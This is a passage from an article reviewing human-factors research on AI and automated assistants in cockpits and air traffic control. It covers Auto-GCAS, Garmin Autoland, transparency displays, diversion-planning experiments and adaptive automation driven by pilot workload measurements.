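The benchmark is harsher than a real cockpit in one important way, because the models had to recall each procedure without a handbook or checklist, whereas human crews memorise only the most urgent items and read the rest. A commercial assistant would have the checklist, which should prevent many of the omissions. The test was easy in other ways, since the captain never interrupted and light aircraft have far fewer systems than an airliner. The scores will date quickly as models improve. Manufacturers may find the method more useful than the ranking,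 especially repeating each task and counting violations that do not show in the final state.

### How Auto-GCAS earned pilots' trust

The US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on some F-16 fighters since 2014. It is conventional automation rather than AI, but it takes control from the pilot, so pilots' experience with it is relevant to assistants that would do the same.

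Auto-GCAS takes over when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. It is meant for pilots who are disoriented or have lost consciousness during a hard manoeuvre. Earlier systems only gave a warning, which an unconscious pilot could not act on, and they were prone to false alarms.

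The developers of Auto-GCAS ranked three principles: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last even though it is the system's purpose. One practical reason for such an order is that pilots can switch the system off, which removes its protection.

To find out when pilots would consider an automatic pull-up a nuisance, the developers of Auto-GCAS had them fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The developers used the results to define the "nuisance budget", which is the time between the point when pilots would no longer consider an automatic recovery a nuisance and the point when the hardest possible pull-up would only just clear the ground. Auto-GCAS has to act within that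 time.

Waiting so long also deals with the base-rate problem, because by the time Auto-GCAS acts, a collision is so close that a false alarm is unlikely. An assistant that plans diversions can't wait that long, because its advice is most useful while the situation is still uncertain.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots with experience of the system. The pilots trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms, but also because they had seen it work repeatedly and it flew the manoeuvre they would have flown themselves. According to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, testing up to 2010 included 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. That is enough testing to rule out frequent failures but not rare ones.

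The pilots also liked two arrowheads on the head-up display, which move toward each other as the aircraft approaches the point where Auto-GCAS would act. The arrowheads help pilots anticipate when the system will act, but Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use them to fly closer to the ground. A pilot who expects the system to always intervene might also take more risks in combat. Either habit would offset some of the safety the system was meant to add.

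Test pilots are unusual users, and several of the researchers worked for organisations that helped develop Auto-GCAS. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) studied the views of the system's engineers and attribute part of its success to how closely the engineers worked with the test pilots' culture. Evidence from ordinary F-16 pilots is therefore an important check on the test pilots' views. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports that, in the study's first year, pilots generally trusted the system appropriately and kept a "healthy skepticism". Pilots said that an activation did not harm their reputation, which removes one possible reason to switch the system off. The researchers also found that the display cue could change how pilots fly, so the test pilots' interviewers were right to be concerned about it.

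The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. In NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gives a newer count of at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. AFRL also states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths caused by controlled flight into terrain. That figure reflects the design target, which the developers based on past accidents. Calculating a success rate in service would also require the number of collisions the system failed to prevent, and a count of unnecessary pull-ups would show how well it stays within the nuisance budget.

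Armed forces have continued to adopt it. It reached the F-35 in 2019, Israel is to install it on its F-16s, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will put it on two of its carrier aircraft.

### The first Autoland emergency

Garmin Autoland is a civilian system that can take over a whole flight. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it can start itself if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure. It chooses an airport, flies there, makes radio calls, lands and shuts down the engines. Garmin (2026) announced in October that more than 2,500 aircraft have the system. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency so far.

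That activation happened on 20 December 2025, when a King Air B200 with two pilots on board lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that Autoland flew the aircraft to an airport near Denver and landed it safely. The pilots were conscious throughout and chose to leave the system on while they monitored it, ready to take over, because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed.

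Autoland flew the aircraft correctly but falsely announced "pilot incapacitation" on the radio. One of the pilots had briefly reported the pressure loss on the emergency frequency, but the tower controller treated the aircraft as having no radio. The aircraft's operator complained that the emergency systems were "all-or-nothing". King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* confirms that a pilot can switch Autoland off after it engages, but doing so would have ended the automatic landing along with the misleading messages.

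The pilots appear to have relied on Autoland sensibly, since they had a reason to use it and kept watching. One successful landing is very little evidence of the system's failure rate, because a system that failed half the time would still have an even chance of succeeding on its first use. Confidence in Autoland has to come mainly from the testing behind its certification. The episode is more informative about design, because the developers had apparently provided no suitable message for a crew that was awake and wanted help.

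### Working with a tool that is often wrong

Air traffic controllers in the UK use software that predicts when two aircraft will come too close together. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two operations rooms and spoke with 12 of them. One recalled that at least half of the conflicts a tool pointed out "were never conflicts", and that controllers had to become good at weeding them out. Another thought a tool was right about 90% of the time and knew from experience when to be careful with it.

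Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge "trust contours". Like contour lines on a map, they mark where a controller's trust in the tool is higher or lower. Controllers learn them by using the tool daily and swapping tips with colleagues on the same shift. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that an AI tool can be useful without being perfectly dependable, as long as its users can recognise where it fails and know what to do instead.

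The earlier team example shows how much this can help. Suppose the assistant is still right 90% of the time overall, but this average combines 99% in routine situations, which make up four-fifths of cases, with 54% in unusual ones. The pilot is right 80% of the time in both. A pilot who knows the difference can follow the assistant in routine situations and ignore it in unusual ones:

Team error = (0.8 × 1%) + (0.2 × 20%) = 4.8%

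This is less than half the error rate of following the assistant every time. To achieve it, the pilot only needs to recognise which kind of situation it is, without having to identify any individual piece of bad advice.

The study has limits as evidence for cockpits. Procter and Rouncefield did not measure how often controllers dismissed a real conflict or relied on the tool when it had missed one. Controllers also see many alerts, so they get practice at judging them. A pilot who sees five false alarms a year would need decades to learn the same lessons on the job, so would have to learn them in a simulator. The controllers' own knowledge may vary too, since different shifts use the same tools in different ways.

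An assistant's limits also have to stay the same long enough for pilots to learn them. Some of the failures in AeroCopilotBench are consistent enough for that. Nine of the 12 models failed every attempt at the Cessna's electrical fire, for example, so an airline or flight school could tell crews to handle that emergency without the assistant. Training cannot prepare pilots in the same way for a model that leaves out a step on one attempt and carries it out on the next. They would have to confirm every item against the checklist, as two human pilots already do for each other.

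## What the assistant should tell the pilot, and when

Pilots need information to check an assistant's advice. If the assistant gives only the name of a diversion airport, the crew must either accept it or plan the diversion from scratch. If it shows everything it considered, they may not have time to read it. Designers therefore have to decide what information to give, at what point in the flight, and whether pilots should see or hear it.

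### Three levels of transparency

US Army researchers developed the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model to organise what a machine should show its operator. It builds on Mica Endsley's theory that people notice the elements of a situation, work out what they mean together and project what will happen next. Chen, Barnes and colleagues define Level 1 as the machine's current actions and plans, Level 2 as its reasoning and Level 3 as its projection of future outcomes, including the uncertainty in those outcomes.

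Suppose thunderstorms close an airliner's destination and the assistant proposes a diversion. It might show the following:

| Level | Pilot's question | What the assistant shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is it proposing? | Airport B, runway 27, with the route on the map |
| 2 | Why? | Airport A is closer, but its crosswind exceeds the aircraft's limit |
| 3 | What will happen, and how sure is it? | Landing in 25 minutes, with an 80% chance of landing on the first approach; the weather report is 30 minutes old |

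Pilots may not need every level every time. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues point out in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* that when time is short, the proposal and its likely outcome may be enough, and reading the reasons could delay the decision too long. They also describe a kind of transparency outside the three levels, in which the system shows its assessment of the user. An assistant that shortens its list of airports because it assesses the crew as overloaded would need to show that assessment too.

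Most support for the model comes from military simulations. Chen and colleagues report that operators performed better with more transparent machines and considered them more trustworthy. Schmitt, Roth and colleagues found better situation awareness and performance with a planning assistant for multi-vehicle missions. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, a 2018 review by Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, concludes that the model helps people calibrate their trust. Jessie Chen, who led the model's development, is an author of all three papers. The wider research is less consistent, and some studies that Sadler and colleagues cite found no effect of transparency on trust.

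### A risk estimate and fewer checks

NASA's Emergency Landing Planner compares runways by the risk of the route, the approach and the landing. In an early simulator test, the display did not make the risks clear. Many pilots preferred long runways even when shorter ones had better weather, and those who chose badly tended to crash.

In *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014) gave 12 commercial pilots three versions of the planner's advice on slides. One listed only the facts about each airport. Another added a probability, such as a 34% chance of completing the approach and landing. The fullest version also gave reasons, such as the landing crosswind being too high. The researchers had to explain in training that 34% was the chance of landing on the first attempt and did not imply a 66% chance of crashing.

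Pilots' trust varied with the amount of explanation. In half the scenarios, the pilots had information that the planner lacked, such as a passenger's illness. More trust is not an improvement in those scenarios if it leads pilots to ignore that information.

Sadler and colleagues then studied behaviour as well as trust. Twelve airline pilots acted as ground operators, each using a later version of the planner to divert six aircraft under time pressure. They trusted the planner most when they saw both the probability and the reasons. Without an explanation, they checked the weather broadcasts or approach charts behind 62% to 65% of recommendations, compared with 28% to 44% when they saw a probability, with or without reasons.

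The researchers also recorded how often pilots looked at other airports:

| Risk of the recommended diversion | No explanation | Probability | Probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High | 73% | 76% | 78% |

A low risk figure thus led many pilots to stop searching, while a high one led them to continue. The written reasons made almost no further difference. The pilots agreed with most of the recommendations. The paper's abstract reports that agreement rose with transparency, but the statistical test showed no significant effect.

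Checking less was harmless in this experiment because the planner always recommended the best option by its own calculations. Checking less also saved time, which the pilots could spend on the riskier aircraft. If some of the low risk figures had been wrong, pilots who checked less would have missed the errors.

### Recommendations or support throughout the flight

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, questioned whether an assistant should start by recommending airports at all. Airline pilots keep a plan B in mind even when nothing is wrong, so an assistant could help with that instead. The researchers asked 32 professional pilots, nearly all first officers, to fly a simulated Airbus A320 alone. A tablet listed nearby airports with their weather, runways, flying time and remaining fuel. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

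- The baseline version appeared only in an emergency and had no AI support.
- The recommendation version also appeared only in an emergency. It ranked the airports, recommended up to three and marked problems in yellow or red.
- The continuous version marked possible problems from the start of the flight, but never recommended an airport.
- The combined version marked problems during normal flight and added recommendations in an emergency.

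In the scenario designed to test over-reliance, a power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, which is close and has good ground connections. But other flights were also diverting there, and Hanover was running out of space. The system did not account for traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only what was in its table.

| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
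|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Only the recommendation version differed significantly from the baseline. The differences between the three AI versions could easily be due to chance, so the study is better evidence of a problem with recommendations than of a solution.

The continuous version could also mislead pilots. It marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, although the pilots considered them safe. Pilots who did not see the colours mentioned the wet runways briefly or not at all, but many who saw them found the red hard to ignore. One said this was why he had looked at Hanover.

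Recommendations saved less time than the researchers expected. After an engine failure near Geneva, pilots decided 119 seconds faster with the combined version than with the baseline, 99 seconds faster with continuous support and 85 seconds faster with recommendations alone. The 85-second difference fell just short of statistical significance.

When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots were 82 seconds faster with the combined version than with recommendations alone, though this result was also just short of the threshold. Many pilots with the combined version had already settled on Casablanca in case of an urgent problem, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who saw only the recommendation had to check it first. Preparation helped less after the engine failure, because the aircraft had flown on by the time the pilots had dealt with the engine.

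### "Does this fit my intention?"

Pilots in the diversion study seldom asked how the AI worked. Three asked why it recommended a particular airport and four asked how it weighted its criteria, but 17 asked what its figures included, for example whether the flying time covered the approach or whether the stopping margin allowed for a technical failure. Zhang and colleagues summarise the main question as "How does the information fit my intention?"

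A pilot's decision can depend on what a displayed figure means. Suppose the display shows 2,000 kg of fuel on arrival, and the crew must keep 1,200 kg in reserve. They can use 800 kg for a delay or a second approach if the figure includes the reserve, or all 2,000 kg if the system has already subtracted it. The label "after reserve" would make clear that the 2,000 kg is all available, which a full account of the ranking algorithm would not.

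Pilots' intentions also depend on the emergency. A hospital matters most after a heart attack, and a repair base after a minor technical fault. The recommendation versions let pilots edit the criteria, which five pilots said they valued. Some relaxed the criteria until the system recommended their preferred airport, then took the result as confirmation. Relaxing the criteria can correct a badly chosen limit, but it can also make a poor decision seem justified. One pilot could not get the system to recommend their preferred airport and reconsidered, which is probably the more useful outcome.

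Training can cover how the AI works, but during a diversion, clear labels for its figures are likely to help more.

### Three ways to offer a new route

Pilots can also tell the assistant what they want. Hentati, Letouze and colleagues studied this in *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, using COMBI, HAIKU's rerouting assistant. Pilots ranked three goals: passenger comfort, airline profitability and their own "cognitive comfort". The assistant then scored possible routes against those goals and treated safety as a fixed requirement.

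Six airline pilots, with an average of 9,045 flying hours, talked through a flight from Marseille to Munich in different kinds of bad weather. They compared three versions, which the researchers labelled with EASA's levels:

| Version | What it offered |
|---|---|
| Decision support (1B) | Three routes that put the pilot's main goal first |
| Cooperation (2A) | One route for minor threats, and three for others |
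| Collaboration (2B) | Two routes: one that shared any losses evenly between the other goals, and one that weighed those losses against the gain in the main goal |

The researchers had expected the more collaborative versions to improve decisions, but the pilots rated decision support the most useful, followed by collaboration and then cooperation. They decided fastest with the cooperative version, though a fast decision is not necessarily a good sign. Hentati and colleagues suggest that pilots may have accepted the single route that version offered just because it was there.

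With six pilots, the researchers could report only trends. The three versions also differed in how many routes they offered, and in all of them the pilot had to request any change to the flight plan. The ratings may therefore reflect the pilots' wish for alternatives more than their views on how much authority an assistant should have.

Pilots also needed the goals explained. They understood passenger comfort and profitability, but found "cognitive comfort" harder to assess. If pilots misunderstand a goal, the assistant could carry out an instruction they did not mean to give.

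### DLR's advisory system

DLR has spent several years developing the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS). *Human System Exploration for the AI-based flight deck decision support system IPAS* (Würfel and Flemisch, 2024) describes how the system gives pilots small pieces of information from its calculations, such as a rating of an airport's runway or weather. Pilots combine these with their own knowledge to work out why the system rates one airport above another, without having to understand the algorithm.

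This depends on pilots reading the symbols correctly. In a test with seven airline pilots, red and green arrows showed how important each factor was to the AI, but some pilots thought they showed whether conditions would get better or worse. The pilots also disagreed about red, which some took to mean "out of limits" and others took to mean only that the AI considered the value bad.

Ternus extended the system to normal flights. Her version shows the route as a vertical timeline, with messages about upcoming events in three categories: information, notifications and warnings. For example, it might warn pilots that the crosswind at the destination now exceeds the airline's limit. Pilots can also see the state of the destination and nearby alternates.

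In her simulator trial, people wrote the system's outputs in advance. Half of the 18 pilots could also open pages showing the reason for each message, its data source, a confidence level and details of each airport. DLR designed these pages with EASA's explainability objectives in mind. The usability score of 75.49 was an average across both groups and two flights. Sixteen of the pilots said they would like to use the system regularly.

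The extra pages did not significantly change the overall trust scores, but they may have affected one answer. On the second flight, pilots who had the extra pages agreed more strongly that they had enough information to trust the system adequately, averaging 3.78 out of 5 compared with 2.67 for pilots without them. The pilots answered several dozen questions about trust, so a single difference could have arisen by chance.

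Several pilots forgot that they could open the explanations, and two started using them only after a reminder on the second flight. Some of the flights therefore did not test the effect of reading the explanations. The experiment also did not include deliberately wrong advice to test whether pilots would catch it.

In interviews, pilots particularly valued seeing the data source, and some wanted a link to the original weather report or notice. They were less sure about the confidence level, because they would need experience to know what a given value meant. In several of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues review, confidence displays helped people rely on AI more appropriately. But a confidence figure is useful only if it is well calibrated, so that the assistant is right about eight times in ten when it reports 80% confidence.

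Pilots may find the probability of a flight outcome easier to use than the assistant's confidence in its recommendation. If the assistant reports a 55% chance of landing on the first approach, the crew knows to plan for a second attempt, whereas with "55% confident in Airport B" they have to guess what might go wrong.

### LISA against a voice language model

An assistant that waits for questions cannot help a pilot who has not noticed the problem. *A Pilot Study*, by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, compared such an assistant with LISA, which monitors the aircraft's instruments and gives short written and spoken alerts. LISA uses rules and machine learning based on reports of past accidents and near-accidents. The other assistant was Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model that is now well out of date. It had access to aircraft manuals and other aviation documents, and pilots could speak or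 type to it.

The simulated flights used a fully loaded single-engine Beech G36 at Telluride, a high mountain airport in Colorado, on a very hot day. In the first scenario, the engine lost some power at take-off, and the pilot had to abandon the take-off. The only sign was an engine speed of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. In the second, the engine worked, but the pilot had to choose the safer runway, keep the flaps up and climb to 14,500 feet. Pilots had two attempts at this second flight.

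| Result | Language model | LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned the take-off in scenario 1 | 0 of 11 | 80% |
| Crashed in scenario 1 | 11 of 11 | Up to 20% |
| Reached 14,500 feet in scenario 2 | 4 of 11 | 100% |
| Crashed in scenario 2 | 7 of 11 | 0% |

Twenty-three pilots volunteered, which leaves at most 12 for LISA. The results exclude any who declined to fly, and the 80% could mean eight pilots out of ten.

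Only two of the 11 pilots with the language model used it in the second scenario. Both asked about the flaps, and both crashed after it wrongly advised them to extend the flaps slightly, as pilots do in many training aircraft. This advice was especially harmful because it confirmed what most of the pilots already believed. The other nine had given up on the model after the first scenario, so for them the comparison was mainly between LISA and no help.

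The difference in results is too large to dismiss, and the pilots did not know which system the researchers had built. But the two assistants differed in several ways. LISA gave short messages without being asked and had live flight data. It also specialised in accidents, and the researchers had modelled the scenarios on real ones. LISA warned pilots against the dangerous runway and reminded them to set the flaps, two of the main things they had to get right. The experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered most, or how a modern language model with the same flight data would perform.

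Both scenarios also contained a real danger, so the study does not show how often LISA would give unnecessary warnings on ordinary flights. The results do support giving a correct, specific warning before the pilot has to ask. They are much weaker evidence on whether short explanations are better than long ones, although many pilots who used the language model complained that it was too wordy.

### Timing, sound and reading time

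A 60-word explanation takes about 15 seconds to read at 240 words a minute and 24 seconds to hear at 150. A pilot has time for that during an hour's cruise, but a take-off run may last only about half a minute. Reading also takes the pilot's eyes off the instruments, and FOCUS, an assistant for startled pilots, showed that people may ignore a tablet altogether in an emergency.

Speech leaves the eyes free but competes with the radio, which is why pilots in the Cranfield study disliked constant narration. Among Ternus's pilots, one wanted a sound for every message, six wanted sounds for notifications and warnings, eight wanted them only for warnings, and three wanted none. With silent messages, some pilots missed new ones when only the number on an icon changed, while several found pop-ups distracting. One pilot suggested a smaller pop-up that is still noticeable.

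The assistant should perhaps give its recommendation after the pilots have made their own decision. Several pilots in the diversion study suggested this, and one compared it to a captain who keeps quiet at first so that the first officer will speak freely. The recommendation then works as a second opinion. But if the crew has only seconds to act, waiting could be worse than the risk of influencing them.

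These findings suggest a possible sequence for an assistant, though nobody has tested it as a whole:

| Moment | What to present | How |
|---|---|---|
| Normal cruise | Nearby airports and their main problems | A quiet display |
| Immediate danger | The action needed, in a few words | A sound or short spoken alert, with matching text |
| Aircraft under control | Options, deciding factors, and fuel and time margins | A display, with more detail on request |
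| After the crew's first choice | The assistant's recommendation, and any factor they may have missed | Short text, with a sound if the choice is unsafe |
| Before and after the flight | How the assistant reaches its advice and where it fails | Training and debriefing |

### When explanations make wrong advice convincing

An explanation can persuade a pilot to accept advice without helping the pilot judge it. In the earlier example of a pilot who is right 80% of the time and an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the effect on the team depends on which advice becomes easier to accept. The acceptance rates below are invented:

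| Effect of the explanation | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Team error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 95% | 60% | 7.7% |
| Makes all advice more convincing | 99% | 80% | 8.6% |
| Helps the pilot find mistakes | 95% | 40% | 6.1% |

A persuasive explanation increases the pilot's trust and agreement but makes the team perform worse. A trial in which the assistant is always right would not reveal this, because every increase in agreement would look like an improvement.

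Research outside aviation shows that explanations can mislead people. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments, some with experts, in which explanations encouraged people to follow wrong advice. They also cite a study in which explanations reduced over-reliance, but only under certain conditions. In the restaurant-review experiment by Schuff and colleagues, changing the form of an explanation made people feel better able to predict what a program would do, but their predictions did not improve.

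The cockpit evidence is less direct. The pilots who followed the recommendation to Hanover could see coloured marks that explained the system's ratings, but the marks did not alert them to the traffic. No group saw the same recommendation without the marks, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. The marks also could not have revealed a factor the system had left out. A list of the factors the assistant has left out might help more, for example "traffic at Hanover not checked".

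### How controllers found an agent's mistakes

Air traffic controllers have used transparency to find faults in computer agents. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to comment aloud while watching two agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules and plans one instruction at a time, while Falcon searches for the best plan for several aircraft together. When a controller selected an aircraft, the display circled the other aircraft that affected the agent's decision. The display also showed Falcon's planned routes.

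The circles helped controllers diagnose mistakes. In one case, Hawk treated a faster aircraft behind a slower one as a risk. The controllers saw that the gap was closing at only 12 knots, which one of them called "basically nothing", and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. They could judge this from the traffic, without knowing how the software worked.

Greater transparency did not always increase trust. One controller said they became more negative about an agent as it repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. If the agent was performing poorly, that loss of trust was appropriate. Falcon's complete plans gave controllers more to check, but one controller said they were "a lot to interpret". Hawk was generally easier to follow.

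These are preliminary findings from controllers who were watching traffic but not directing it. Procter and colleagues also did not measure whether the displays led to better decisions. Pilots in an emergency would have less time to study an agent's plan, but they could use the same approach if the assistant explained its advice in terms of things they can check, such as wind, fuel and runway length.

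*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which covers AI agents in a digital model of UK airspace, describes another form of explanation that people can check. The explanation gives a condition that would have changed the agent's decision. For example, the agent would have left an aircraft alone if another had been higher. In a cockpit, the equivalent might be "Airport A would rank first if its crosswind were below 25 knots." The crew could then ask the tower for the latest wind.

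## Adapting to the pilot while remaining easy to learn

In most of the examples so far, designers decided in advance what the assistant would show and when. An adaptive assistant makes some of those decisions during the flight, according to the situation or the pilot's condition. Its help can be more relevant at the time, but the pilot has more behaviours to learn and fewer chances to see each one.

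### Who decides to change the system

*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army, distinguishes three kinds of automation. With static automation, the division of work stays the same unless the pilot switches a mode on or off, as with an ordinary autopilot. With adaptable automation, the pilot adjusts how much the system does. Adaptive automation makes that adjustment itself, using measurements of the pilot or facts about the flight.

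The diversion assistant that shortens its list of airports under high workload is adaptive. An adaptable version might let the pilot shorten the list with a button, and a static one would always show all three airports.

The adaptable version is easier to learn because the pilot causes every change and so knows when it happens. However, changing it takes attention when the pilot has least to spare. The pilot also has to recognise the need for help, and people tend to misjudge their own performance and workload, according to *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022). An adaptive version avoids both problems if it correctly estimates when the pilot needs help.

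Adaptation can involve more than taking over tasks. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) describes systems that change who does a task, when it happens, how the person and the machine exchange information, or what information appears. Airliner alerting systems, for example, already hold back minor warnings during take-off and landing. Crews can easily learn that rule because they always know which phase of flight they are in.

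There is little evidence on adaptive automation from working systems. Vogl and colleagues narrowed 2,555 search results to 133 relevant papers, but only 13 of those applied adaptive automation in aviation. Most of the others were reviews or proposals. Even among the 13, one is the experiment in which airline pilots used NASA's planner to divert six aircraft, and that planner did not respond to the pilots' state.

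Research in other industries is more extensive. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance and safety.

### The adaptive loop

An adaptive assistant repeats five steps, and each can fail in its own way:

1. Sense the pilot or the situation. Sensors can slip, pick up movement or lose the signal. Facts such as altitude and phase of flight are easier to measure than a pilot's mental state.
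2. Estimate the workload. A fast heartbeat can come from fear or effort as well as a heavy workload, and software that works for one person may not work for another.
3. Choose a change. The estimate may be right and the help wrong. Feigh and colleagues give the example of a system that offers a pilot routine weather updates after an engine failure, when the pilot needs nearby landing sites.
4. Apply the change. It may interrupt the pilot at a bad moment, or the pilot may not realise who is now responsible for a task. The pilots who tested Cranfield's automatic checklist had this problem when it stopped halfway.
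5. Withdraw the change. Help that ends too early leaves the pilot with a sudden burden, and help that continues too long can leave the pilot with too little to do.

If each step goes right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole loop works only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Feigh and colleagues note that researchers have paid more attention to when help should start than to how long it should last or when to withdraw it. They point out that unexpected autopilot disconnections have contributed to accidents.

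*Adaptive automation*, a driving experiment, compared two ways of shifting control when another task distracted the driver. In the first, automated steering switched on when the driver became distracted. In the second, the automation drove until the driver became distracted, then forced the driver to take over. Drivers reported the lowest workload with the first version. The automated steering never failed, so the experiment does not show how distracted drivers would have coped with a fault. Still, the result suggests that an assistant should not hand back work just because the pilot seems inattentive.

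### One threshold or two

Suppose an assistant estimates workload on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives help at 0.7 or above. Six readings, ten seconds apart, are 0.68, 0.72, 0.69, 0.71, 0.66 and 0.48. The table compares the results of this rule and two alternatives.

| Rule | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.48 | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 0.7 | Off | On | Off | On | Off | Off | 4 |
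| On at 0.7, off at 0.5 | Off | On | On | On | On | Off | 2 |
| Average of the last three readings, threshold at 0.7 | Off | Off | Off | On | Off | Off | 2 |

With a single threshold, the display changes four times in 40 seconds, although the pilot's workload hardly changes for most of that time. *SAHRTA* (2020), a paper on human-robot teams, warns of a "yo-yo effect" in which frequent switching itself adds to workload. It describes the right switching frequency as an open question.

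With separate thresholds for starting and stopping, the pilot gets 40 seconds of uninterrupted help. Engineers call the gap between the thresholds hysteresis, and household thermostats use it for the same reason. Averaging also halves the number of switches, but in this example the help arrives 20 seconds later and lasts only 10 seconds.

A weakness of the two-threshold rule is that the help never ends if the workload settles at 0.6, even though 0.6 would not have been enough to start it. The last reading, 0.48, is also ambiguous. The workload may have fallen because the emergency is over or because the assistant has taken over some of the work. In the second case, withdrawing the help will push the workload back up and restart the cycle, however wide the gap between the thresholds.

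A designer could avoid this by withdrawing help at a natural break, such as the end of a checklist, or by asking the pilot first.

### Guidance that follows brain activity

*AdaptiveCoPilot* is one of the few cockpit studies to test a complete loop of measuring the pilot's state and adapting to it. Sensors estimate changes in blood oxygen at the front of the pilot's brain by measuring how much near-infrared light the tissue absorbs. Software then labels the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, optimal or overloaded.

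A small language model, Microsoft's PHI-3, receives these labels along with the pilot's current task and where the pilot is looking. It follows 28 rules to choose the form and amount of guidance, which can be a ghostly hand pointing to the next control, a spoken instruction or a text window. An overloaded pilot gets mainly the hand and only essential information, while an underloaded one gets more detail in several forms.

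Eight licensed pilots tried the system in a virtual-reality Black Hawk helicopter. Five were recreational aeroplane pilots, two were fighter pilots and flight instructors, and only one flew Black Hawks. Each completed nine procedures from the preflight checklist under three conditions: with the checklist and error alerts alone, with additional cues in a randomly chosen form, and with adaptive cues. The table compares the adaptive cues with the other two conditions.

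| Measure | Compared with the checklist alone | Compared with random cues |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory in the optimal state | More often | More often |
| Attention in the optimal state | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Perception in the optimal state | More often | Less often |
| Errors | About 55% more | No significant difference |
| Completion time | No significant difference | No significant difference |

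The paper's abstract reports that the adaptive cues reduced completion time, but the statistical test does not support this.

The clearest benefit was for working memory, where the odds of an optimal state were about twice as high as with the checklist alone and four times as high as with random cues. But the same software that selected the cues also measured this benefit, and the pilots made more errors. The researchers suspect that the pilots became complacent and followed the cues without concentrating. If so, the brain state that the software classifies as optimal may not be the best one for checking an aircraft.

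The researchers could not use some of the brain data from two of the eight pilots. The language model also repeatedly confused attention problems with perception problems, which made it harder to select suitable help. The task was a preflight check, so the results provide little evidence of how the system would work in an emergency.

The researchers interviewed these eight pilots and five others who tried the system. Most liked it, and one said it gave the next step without irrelevant details. They also had several objections:

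- The paper checklist should stay. "If the plane fails, the paper checklist is still there," one pilot said.
- Pilots who get used to the guidance might react more slowly, or panic if it fails or arrives late.
- The system should defer to the pilot's judgment, especially in an emergency.
- After a mistake, the cues showed one pilot what to do next but not which step to go back to.
- Instructors teach in different ways and would want to set their own preferences.

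Studies of air traffic controllers are more encouraging. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* cites two in which controllers performed better when their brain activity determined how much assistance they received. Controllers' work differs from a preflight check, and together the results suggest that the benefit depends heavily on the task and the kind of help.

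### Adaptation that nobody notices

van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues (2025), in *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System*, tested adaptive training with 15 Dutch military pilots, half of whom had no more than 35 flying hours. Electrodes recorded each pilot's brain activity during a two-minute exercise, and software classified the workload as low or high. After a low reading the next exercise was one level harder, and after a high reading it was one level easier. The five levels ran from clear weather to heavy fog with a false horizon.

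Each pilot flew five exercises that adapted in this way and five that simply became harder. No pilot noticed that one session adapted to their workload, though ten noticed that the levels came in a different order. Performance, engagement and reported workload did not differ significantly between the two sessions.

One likely reason is that the classifier often failed to distinguish between easy and hard exercises. For five of the 15 pilots, its output was the same at every level of difficulty. The adaptive session started at level 3, so a pilot whose workload was always classified as "high" would have dropped to level 1 and stayed there. The researchers had trained the classifier on six other pilots, using a listening task to raise their workload. It may have learned to detect the effort of listening, which would not help it detect the effort of flying in fog.

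After the researchers explained the difference, ten pilots said they preferred the adaptive session. One liked it because he or she could not predict what was coming, as in a real aircraft. Although such unpredictability can be useful in a training exercise, it is a fault in an assistant.

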